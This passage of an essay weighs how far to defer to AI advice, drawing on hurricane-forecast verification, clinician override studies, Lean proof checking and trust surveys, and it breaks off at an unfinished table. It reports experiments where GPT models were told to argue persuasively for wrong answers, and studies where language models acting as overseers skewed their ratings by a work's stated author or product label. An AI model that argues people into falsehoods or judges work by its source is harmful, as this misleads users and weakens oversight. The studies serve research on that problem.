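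This reply does not fully answer the objection. A thermometer that worked last year still works this year, but the tool may become less reliable as patients, drugs and medical guidelines change. Some dangerous cases are also too rare to have appeared in the record. The 200 reviewed decisions give the clinic a reason to follow the tool on ordinary renewals, but much less reason to follow it for a pregnant patient if the sample included none. For that patient, the clinic would need other evidence, such as tests on invented cases, or a doctor's decision. Durán would agree, since he also denies that accuracy is enough.

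### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters already decide how far to trust AI systems partly by scoring their predictions. The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts of the path and wind speed of storms in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific every six hours, after its forecasters consult many computer models. Most of the older global models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's model learned from historical records. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in these records that are too subtle for a person to extract. DeepMind's model is the kind of opaque model that Duede has in mind.

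*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Center scores every forecast, including its own. After a storm, analysts prepare a "best track", a smoothed account of the storm's position and strength over time. The track error is the distance between the predicted position and the best-track position at the same time. The Center compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so that missing forecasts for difficult storms do not improve a model's average. It also leaves out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time.

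Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so the Center also scores a simple formula that predicts a storm's path using only its recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. In the Atlantic in 2025, the formula's two-day predictions were off by 190.6 nautical miles on average (a nautical mile is 1.85 km), and the official forecasts by 53.4. The official forecasts' "skill" is the percentage by which their average error was smaller than the formula's, (190.6 − 53.4) ÷ 190.6, or 72%.

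The table gives average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. It leaves out the first storms of the season, which came before Google's model was available.

| Forecast | Number | Google DeepMind | Official forecast | European physics model | US physics model (GFS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day ahead | 170 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 37.8 | 46.0 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 102.7 | 128.6 |
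| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 174.5 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 35.1 | 30.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 71.0 | 78.2 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 87.3 | 111.9 | 136.1 | 159.1 |

Three days ahead, Google's errors were 18% smaller than the official forecast's in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. Five days ahead, the official forecast was slightly better than Google's in the Atlantic but clearly worse in the eastern Pacific. The European physics model had been the best individual model for Atlantic tracks over the three seasons from 2023 to 2025, so a forecaster who relied on reputation would have chosen it over Google's. One season is a short record, especially because successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors.

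Google's model has continued to do well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. By those figures, the model has forecast track better than every other publicly available model, and has beaten the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. These are mid-season figures, and the Center's report on 2025 did not appear until 30 March 2026.

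A good record of predicting a storm's path is a poor guide to how well a model will predict its strength. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, Google's wind-speed errors were larger than the official forecast's at every range from 12 hours to five days. The European Centre's AI model predicted paths better than the Centre's physics model did. But it had essentially no skill at predicting wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Anyone who trusted its wind forecasts because of its path forecasts, or because of the European Centre's name, would have made a serious mistake.

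The scores affect what forecasters do. According to a National Weather Service interview with the Center's Wallace Hogsett, staff and their partners tested AI models before using them in operational decisions, and began using them as guidance during the 2025 season. A Center program also combines several models' forecasts, weighting each by its past performance and correcting for its usual errors. The public benefits from the official forecast's record. The cone on a hurricane map, which marks where the centre of the storm will probably go, is wide enough to have contained two-thirds of the official errors over the previous five years, so people can see how far off the forecast might be without knowing any meteorology.

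The forecasters consider a model's consistency as well as its average error. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors, but its predictions jumped back and forth. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner and more steadily. Someone who has to order an evacuation needs a forecast that does not reverse itself every six hours. Average track error does not measure this, so the Center reports consistency separately.

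Rare failures, which worry Duede, appear in these records too. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecast's average track error was higher than its median at every range, because forecasts for a few storms, such as Philippe in 2023, were badly wrong. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard for the models to forecast. The winds steering it were weak, and the models disagreed widely about its path. NOAA, the Center's parent agency, reported that Google's model did considerably better than the other individual models and at least about as well as the official forecast. That is encouraging, but one storm cannot show how well the model will forecast the next unusual storm.

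The National Hurricane Center is not completely independent of Google, whose engineers developed the model with scientists at the Center and Colorado State University. One of the verification report's four authors works at Colorado State. The Center also scores its own forecasts, which gives it a motive to be lenient. Still, it reported that Google's model had beaten it and that it had narrowly missed its own target for two-day track errors in the Atlantic. Anyone can also download its individual errors since 1970 from its *Forecast Verification* page. Because satellites make a storm's path public, a dishonest score would be hard to hide.

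### What medicine, law and research advice lack

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to score. Everyone learns within five days where the storm went. Records grow quickly, since the Center made 240 forecasts for the Atlantic alone in 2025, which was a low number for a year. All the models forecast the same storm at the same time. The forecast has no effect on the storm, so scorers can compare every prediction with a single outcome.

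Prescription renewals are common enough to build a track record, but the outcomes that would show whether a decision was right are private and take time to appear. The decision also affects the outcome, so if a tool refuses a renewal and the patient stays well, nobody learns what would have happened if she had kept taking the tablets. Reviewers can give several tools the same charts, but then they have to score the answers against a doctor's judgement. Some medical tasks are closer to forecasting. When a system reads a scan for cancer, a biopsy may settle the question within days. But doctors mostly take biopsies from patients whose scans look suspicious, so cancers the system missed can stay hidden for longer.

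Legal advice is even harder to score. Lawsuits can take years, many end in confidential settlements, and a client can lose despite excellent advice. Predictions of how a court will decide a pending appeal are easier to score, because the ruling is public and every system can predict it beforehand.

Advice about which research to pursue has almost none of the features that help hurricane forecasters. Each project is different, the results may take a decade, and nobody finds out what an abandoned project would have discovered. Narrower questions, such as whether another laboratory will get the same result from an experiment, are much easier to check. But a system that answers those questions well may still be bad at choosing projects, just as the European Centre's AI model predicted a hurricane's path well but its strength badly.

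## The case for weighing all the evidence or checking the answer

Suppose the clinic has chosen a tool whose record shows that it is more accurate on renewals than the clinic's own doctors. One doctor thinks the tool's recommendation to renew is wrong. She could drop her opinion, weigh it against the recommendation, or check the chart to find out which is right.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption is the view that a person who defers to an authority should drop her own opinion on the question. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for authorities that tell people what to do, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to authorities on what to believe. On Zagzebski's account, the authority's verdict replaces the person's own reasons instead of being added to them.

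The main argument for this view concerns track records. Raz imagines knowing that an authority makes fewer mistakes than he does on some range of questions. He makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. He is wrong only as often as the authority when he ends up siding with it, but as often as before when he still sides with himself. He can therefore match the authority only by following it every time.

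Suppose the tool is right about 99% of renewals, the doctor's quick judgement is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each answers only yes or no. In 1,000 renewals, both would be right 891 times and both would be wrong once. They would disagree on the other 108, where the tool would be right 99 times and the doctor 9 times. If she always follows the tool, 990 decisions are right. If she follows her own judgement in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, 945 are right.

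The argument works only if she has good reason to think the tool is more accurate than she is. The clinic therefore can't use preemption to choose which tool to follow, and it still needs evidence of accuracy, such as a track record.

In a well-known counterexample, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's verdict has replaced the patient's own reasons, she seems to have no grounds for refusing. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be more confident that nobody should take that many pills than that this doctor is a good guide to her health, so she should stop treating him as an authority. This is sensible, but it requires the patient to keep using her own knowledge to check the doctor's advice.

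### Lange's total evidence view

Lange asks whether people should treat AI systems in this way. He calls a system an artificial epistemic authority if it does for a user what a human authority would, because it is reliable and better placed than the user to get the right answer in that domain, even if it has no beliefs. The comparison with human experts is disputed, but *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) defends a modest version, in which AI can be a source of authority without being an expert. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify, since they would need sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing checks on their reliability and some way for users to notice when to stop trusting them.

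Lange rejects preemption even for a system that qualifies. Philosophers had already raised three objections to it, and he thinks each is stronger for AI. First, an authority may have overlooked something the user knows, and a system's success encourages users to assume that it has already considered everything. Second, people can become attached to a bad authority. Human authorities may show that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange argues that AI systems give fewer such signs. Third, a user who gives up her own reasons may get none in return. This objection applies better to a system that only labels X-rays than to a language model, which will give reasons on request, though those reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

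On Lange's alternative, the total evidence view, the system's output is one reason among the user's others. In practice, the user defers by default, and withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

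This rule avoids most of the loss in the example. The doctor would follow the tool on ordinary renewals, because her disagreeing with a more accurate tool is not one of the four situations. Weighing the two opinions correctly gives the same result, because when they disagree, the tool is 11 times as likely to be right as she is (99 cases against 9). The 45 lost decisions came from giving her own judgement too much weight.

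The fourth situation could make her more accurate than the tool. Suppose a patient tells her about fainting spells that aren't in the chart. If she overrides the tool in only ten such cases and is right in seven, she corrects seven mistakes and adds three, so 994 decisions are right. Defenders of preemption can reply that she was the better authority in those ten cases, so their view never required her to defer. But then both views lead to the same decisions, and the clinic's accuracy depends on whether its doctors can recognise the exceptions.

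Lange also values weighing the evidence for reasons other than accuracy. It keeps experts in practice, so they can still challenge a system when it fails. Lange (2026) also argues that in psychotherapy, letting a chatbot's verdict replace the patient's own reasoning undermines the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy is meant to develop. A blood-pressure clinic has less reason to accept extra mistakes for these benefits.

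### Whether people override at the right times

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person's overrides of an AI help. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person accepts its answer whenever the two agree. The pair then beats the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right, since each right override removes a mistake and each wrong one adds one.

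They applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a decision, saw advice from a real or simulated AI system, and decided again. An override here means a clinician kept an answer that the AI contradicted. The last two columns of the table follow from the studies' counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right | AI mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
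| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% | 66% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 29% |
| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% | 49% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% | 39% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% | 63% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% | 42% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% | 86% |

In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, fewer than half of the clinicians' overrides were right, and they would have done better by always following the AI. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, and the two together were more accurate than either alone. This supports Raz's argument where the system is clearly better. However, the first four studies all used simulated AI, and clinicians might learn a real product's weaknesses over time.

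People sometimes weigh advice badly because they count the same evidence twice. A doctor worried by a kidney test may feel surer when the tool also advises against renewal, although the tool's advice rests on the same test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who make this mistake. Advice helps them when they and the AI know different things, but when both rely on largely the same information, it is better to let one of them decide alone. On this model, the doctor's opinion is worth most when it rests on information the tool lacks, such as the unrecorded fainting spells.

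A clinic could also stop asking doctors to do the weighing. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. In simulations using judgements from ten existing datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. People who saw correct advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. The second person rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people shown the advice, but wrong answers were less common. The procedure needs one doctor's judgement on every case and a second doctor's on between 22% and 49% of them, so the clinic would save much less time.

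### Checking the answer itself

If the clinic could check each answer easily and conclusively, it would not need to rely on the developer's reputation or a track record. Mathematicians can now come close to this with Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program called the kernel can check every step.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. One counterexample was enough to refute it, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains. Nobody has to consider OpenAI's reputation to accept this result, because Lean would have accepted the same file from an unknown student.

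This kind of checking has also become much quicker. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes using AI to translate a major theorem about the equations of fluid flow into Lean. The translation took Armstrong and collaborators roughly 48 hours and ran to 414,000 lines of code.

But a proof can be valid and still prove something other than what its readers had in mind. A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that it does not show that the statement means what the reader thinks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in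 Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be noticed. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof would pass. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so. Similarly, the December proof covers one exotic sphere and leaves out the accompanying papers' claim that there are infinitely many.

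Lean's documentation recommends guarding against a substituted statement by writing the intended theorem separately, in a trusted setting, and using a tool to confirm that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. Somebody still has to state the intended theorem correctly, and *Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats this as the part of the work that has to stay with people. It can be a large job. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

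The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Most people who rely on a certificate trust both Lean, which has had at least one soundness bug, and whoever ran the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide access to a much larger one. Checking therefore moves deference from a proof's author to the checker, which is still a large improvement because the same checker works for every proof and anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check.

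Renewals have no equivalent of Lean. Software could confirm that each renewal follows the clinic's written rules, such as requiring a recent kidney test. But a renewal can follow every rule and still be wrong for the patient, so a doctor would have to review it, which costs money and does not catch every mistake.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

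cost of checking < error rate × loss per error × share of errors the check catches

Suppose a doctor's check costs $40, a wrong renewal costs $5,000 on average, and the check catches 80% of wrong renewals. Checking a wrong renewal then saves the clinic an average of $5,000 × 0.8 = $4,000. Checking saves money overall if more than $40 ÷ $4,000, or 1%, of renewals are wrong.

An 80% catch rate may be optimistic. In the seven clinical studies, clinicians corrected between 29% and 86% of the AI's mistakes, and only those reading spinal X-rays corrected more than 80%. With the 49% catch rate from the bleeding-risk study, the threshold rises to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that a check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the bleeding-risk study, clinicians corrected 414 of the AI's mistakes but overturned 702 of its right answers. If both kinds of error are equally harmful,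 a check like that does more harm than good, even when it is free. The clinic would do better with a check that adds new information, such as a fresh blood test.

The doctor's quick opinion should seldom decide the matter, but it can show which cases to check. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong in 1% of cases, so checking all 1,000 renewals would cost $40,000 and save $40,000. When the doctor and the tool agreed, the tool was wrong in only 1 of 892 cases, so a check would save about $4.50 on average. When they disagreed, it was wrong in 9 of 108, so a check would save about $333. Checking only the disagreements would cost $4,320 and save $36,000, so the clinic would save money overall as long as each of her 1,000 quick opinions cost less than about $32. The gain would be smaller if she and the tool tended to make the same mistakes.

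All these calculations need an error rate for the clinic's own kind of renewal. If the clinic handles 10,000 renewals a year, checking them all costs $400,000. With an 80% catch rate, checking saves $1.2 million if the tool is wrong 3% of the time, but only $200,000 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. A developer's famous name may suggest that the rate is low, but the clinic needs a record in the domain to determine whether it is above or below 1%, the rate at which the savings equal the cost of checking. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes more than the small firm's 200 cases.

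## What users, overseers and regulators go by now

Before the clinic can decide how much to check, it needs an error rate for its own kind of renewal. Most people who take advice from an AI system have never seen such a figure, so they have to go by something else. The names they say they trust in surveys are not always what changes their decisions in experiments.

### The names people trust

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Anthropic's Claude for 7%. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, and the figure for Gemini was 60%. Zou thinks these non-users were probably relying on the fame of OpenAI and Google. Only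 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it put it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users.

The survey only partly supports Zou's conclusion that lesser-known products have to earn trust through use. Fame seems to have given ChatGPT and Gemini a head start among people who had not used them. But trust in ChatGPT was also 24 points higher among its users, at about 78%, so Claude gained more mainly because it started lower. Use may not have caused either rise, since people who already trust a product are also more likely to start using it. Zou acknowledges that a single survey cannot separate these explanations.

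Trust in Zou's paper also largely means expecting a company to handle sensitive information responsibly. A patient could trust a company with her medical history but doubt its advice on medication. Even on data, many respondents cannot have been relying on the facts, since roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant's developer trains models on their conversations. Zou works for Profound, which sells marketing software, though the paper describes its methods in detail.

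One result suggests that some users choose an assistant for its performance in a particular domain. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, despite its small share of the overall market. Programmers can run code and see whether it works, so they may have found out for themselves which assistant writes it best. They may equally have followed colleagues or benchmark rankings.

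All of Zou's respondents used AI. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) uses a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people, including non-users, in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. The table gives the averages.

| Product | Share who trust it | Share who trust it minus share who distrust it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | +12 points |
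| Google Gemini | 18% | +7 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% | +5 |
| Meta AI | 12% | −4 |

Fewer than 10% trusted any other product on the list, mainly because few people had heard of them. But being well known does not guarantee trust. As many people trusted Meta AI as trusted Copilot, but more people distrusted Meta AI than trusted it, even though Meta reaches an enormous audience through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

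The Reuters Institute also asked people why they trusted the AI-written answers that now appear above search results. Half of those who had seen such answers trusted them. Many mentioned speed and convenience, and many thought AI knows more because it draws on vast amounts of information. People can believe this without knowing how often the answers are right. Some respondents said they checked answers on health or politics elsewhere, but only a third of those who had seen AI answers said they often or always clicked the links. Among people who get news from chatbots, 44% trust it and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

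People's trust in a product also depends on where they live and how much they earn. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, scores each brand by the share of adults who trust it "to do the right thing" minus the share who do not. ChatGPT scored 80 points in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. Americans and Canadians use essentially the same product, mostly in the same language, so its accuracy can hardly explain the gap between them. Within the United States, leading AI brands averaged 24 points among people earning over $100,000 and 8 among those earning less than $50,000.

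Many people have no opinion of the developers to go by. In spring 2026, 44% of American adults had no opinion of OpenAI and 73% had none of Anthropic. Even so, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after average trust in the brands began to fall in October 2025. Measuring how much people rely on AI systems therefore requires observing what they do with the advice.

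### The same system under two descriptions

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, varied only what people believed about a system. Forty-two students from computer science courses first did a practice job interview by video. Some days later, a web application showed them scores from 0 to 100 for how concise and how anxious their answers had been, along with advice on improving. The students thought an AI model had produced the scores and advice, but three trained researchers had scored the interviews by hand and picked the advice from a prepared list.

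Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model, using a decision tree (a simple chain of yes-or-no tests) and 150 interview transcripts from the university. The other half read that Meta AI had built it as a deep neural network, trained on 63 million news articles and then adjusted using more than 100 interview transcripts. The first description ended with the words "Model complexity: Basic" and the second with "Advanced". Everyone had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing.

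The table shows how much the advanced description changed the students' responses. An effect size of 0 means the two groups did not differ, and researchers usually call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the description had no effect.

| Measure | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own scores close to the system's | 0.42 | 0.007 |
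| Student moved earlier scores towards the system's | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Agreement with the written advice | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| Willingness to apply the advice | 0.31 | 0.044 |
| Willingness to use the system again | not significant | 0.061 |
| Trust in the system | not significant | 0.269 |

The evidence is suggestive at best. With six measures, one or two may look significant by chance, and only the first two rows would pass the usual strict correction (0.05 ÷ 6, or about 0.008). Still, those two rows concern what the students did with the scores, which is closer to deference than their opinion of the system is. The students' stated trust hardly differed between the groups, although 42 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

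Chu and colleagues warn that large companies might gain an unfair advantage if people judge AI by its origin. Their experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from Meta's name, because the two descriptions also differed in the method and the amount of data. A student may have been impressed by the neural network or the 63 million articles, or may have believed the word "Advanced". To isolate the effect of the brand, researchers would have to give everyone the same technical description and change only the name. The result also doesn't prove that the students relied on the system too much, since its feedback was reasonably good under both descriptions.

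Other research gives another reason not to credit Meta's name. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) cites earlier findings that people tend to trust AI from universities and research institutes more than AI from private companies. If that held for these students, the basic model should have gained trust from its university connection, and must have lost more from its technical description.

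### Learning from right and wrong answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether people who use an assistant repeatedly learn how reliable it is, whatever they believed at first.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, rating their confidence each time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers had instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had chosen, right or wrong.

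The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. For some participants it argued for the right answer every time, for others half the time, and for the rest never. Every adviser agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so nobody could judge it by how often it agreed. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation in some versions of the experiment and never learned it in others.

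| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students, a question they were unsure of) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students, a question they were unsure of) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (students sure of a right answer) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (students sure of a right answer) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
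| 4 (adults, AI adviser) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (adults, human adviser) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment is the strictest test, because Jones and colleagues assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. In the last conversation, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). With feedback, students followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had given four wrong answers in a row. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

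Students did notice some differences in accuracy. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers it argued for but only 48% of the false ones. In the second experiment, students guessed that the assistant that had always been right made fewer mistakes than the others. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

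Feedback helped a great deal but did not solve the problem completely. In the first experiment, students who had just watched an assistant get four answers wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% then took its advice on a question they were unsure of. A clinic could expect something similar from a tired doctor who has a low opinion of a tool but no better idea about the case.

A good record can also mislead people. In the last conversation of the third experiment, everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one, and feedback raised the share who switched from 38% to 67% for the assistant with the perfect record. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so it is understandable that these students trusted an assistant that had been right four times out of four over their own certainty.

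Trust in the AI adviser started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the adviser proved itself. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people switched to the adviser's answer when it disagreed with them in the first conversation. After four right answers, 90% did, which was not a significant rise. The comparison was slightly unfair because more of the first answers were true. When the researchers allowed for that, they found a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably does add some trust, though a bad one has a larger effect. This matters for the small firm in the clinic's case, which hopes its 200 checked renewals will win it customers. If people already believe AI advice before seeing any evidence, the main use of a record may be to put them off systems that do badly.

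Over all five conversations, people agreed with the AI adviser 83% of the time and with the human 65%, and only the AI gained clearly from a good record. The researchers had not told anyone whether the adviser was human, though 94% of those who had the AI recognised it. But the experiment shows little about how people would choose between an AI system and a pharmacist, because the human advisers were other participants, often with no knowledge of the subject. Human advisers who were given the right answer to defend still made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. False claims such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall" make a stranger less credible even when the answer turns out to be right.

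Part of the AI's influence came from conversation. In the third experiment, 42% of students who discussed the question with the assistant switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message giving its answer. The source's record also mattered when students saw only the message. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had been right, and 6% followed one that had been wrong. In conversation, assistants that flattered people were more likely to persuade them, although this is only a correlation.

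Most participants were students, nobody earned money for right answers, and real assistants do not normally set out to defend falsehoods. Higher stakes might have made people more careful. But the feedback was far better than most users get: immediate, certain and about the specific answer. A programmer whose code fails gets similar feedback, while a doctor who renews blood-pressure tablets seldom learns that a dose was wrong, and so is closer to the participants who got no feedback.

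### Accuracy figures and labels

A published accuracy figure could substitute for feedback that users never receive. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested this idea in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), before today's chatbots existed. Laypeople predicted the results of speed dates with the help of a model. The researchers varied the accuracy they claimed for the model and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's, and the effect of the claimed accuracy depended on the observed accuracy. So users respond to a stated figure, and their own experience can change how much weight they give it if they learn which predictions were right.

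In an experiment by Pfeuffer, 100 people looked at advertisements for smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products carried a traffic-light label rating their trustworthiness from low to high, in the style of the Nutri-Score on European food. The label combined seven criteria that the European Commission has proposed for trustworthy AI. The higher the rating, the more people trusted the product, the more willing they were to use it and the more money they thought it was worth. The rating did not change their opinion of the brand.

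Products without any label did about as well as those with a middling one, which Pfeuffer had also found in an earlier study of data security labels. People apparently assume that an unlabelled product is average, so when disclosure is voluntary, a firm whose product would earn a low rating does better by leaving the label off. The same presumably applies to a firm that keeps quiet about a poor record on renewals. Pfeuffer prefers labels with several levels to a single seal of approval, because a customer who sees no seal cannot tell whether the product failed or never applied.

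The experiment shows that people believe labels, but it cannot show that labels help them choose well, because nobody could try the products. A misleading label might have been just as convincing. A single rating that combines privacy, fairness and safety is also a crude guide for a clinic, because a tool that often gets doses wrong could still be rated highly.

Some evidence suggests that ignorance keeps people from protecting their privacy more than indifference does. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but concern only weakly predicted what they did about it. People who knew whether their assistant's developer trained on conversations had taken, on average, 0.34 more of the five protective measures listed, such as deleting their history, while each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only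 0.17 more. These are correlations, and people who take precautions may simply read more about them.

### Overseers and the author's name

The name attached to a piece of work can influence how overseers judge it. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale tested AI overseers for this in *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked four language models how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 social, political and health topics. They presented the same statements with no author, or attributed them to another AI model or to a person of a particular nationality. Without an author, the four models' ratings agreed more than 90% of the time. When the researchers attributed statements to a Chinese author, all four models gave lower scores, including the one made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

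In a smaller experiment, reported in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged their own and each other's blog posts. The posts appeared with no label, the true product name or a false one. Posts labelled "Claude" scored higher and posts labelled "Gemini" scored lower, whichever product had written them. A false label moved the share of preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings by up to 12.

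These are the largest shifts the researchers found, and both experiments used material that can be judged partly by taste. A model has less scope for favouritism when it checks a dose against a known correct answer, but much of what overseers check has no such answer. An easy remedy is for whoever sets up an AI overseer to remove the developer's name before the overseer sees the work.

There seems to be no comparable evidence on professional human overseers. The physicians who compared OpenEvidence with general models did not see the products' names, so their choices cannot show whether the names would have influenced them. The students in the interview experiment were judging feedback on themselves and were not responsible for catching errors. Expertise may offer some protection, but Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability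 were no harder to talk out of their answers. Few of them, however, claimed advanced knowledge. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted better.

An experiment to fill this gap would be simple to design. Researchers could take 100 recommended renewals, plant mistakes in ten of them, and give the same set to two groups of doctors. One group would believe the recommendations came from a famous laboratory, and the other that they came from an unknown firm. If the first group caught six of the ten mistakes and the second caught eight, the laboratory's name would have doubled the number of missed mistakes from two to four.

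An overseer's presence can itself lead people to rely on an AI system's advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice either from an AI system alone or from the system and a banker who had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had taken part, especially on riskier investments, but not because they thought it was more accurate. The bankers did not make the advice worse, so the extra reliance did no harm. But if a clinic's doctors approved every renewal without reading it, their signatures might reassure patients just as much.

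### Size in the law

Regulators consider how large an AI model is and how much its developer earns. In the European Union and California, greater size brings more duties. The FDA's precertification pilot took the opposite approach, in which a company's good practices could have led to a lighter review.

Both laws start from the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in single arithmetic operations.

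| Law | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
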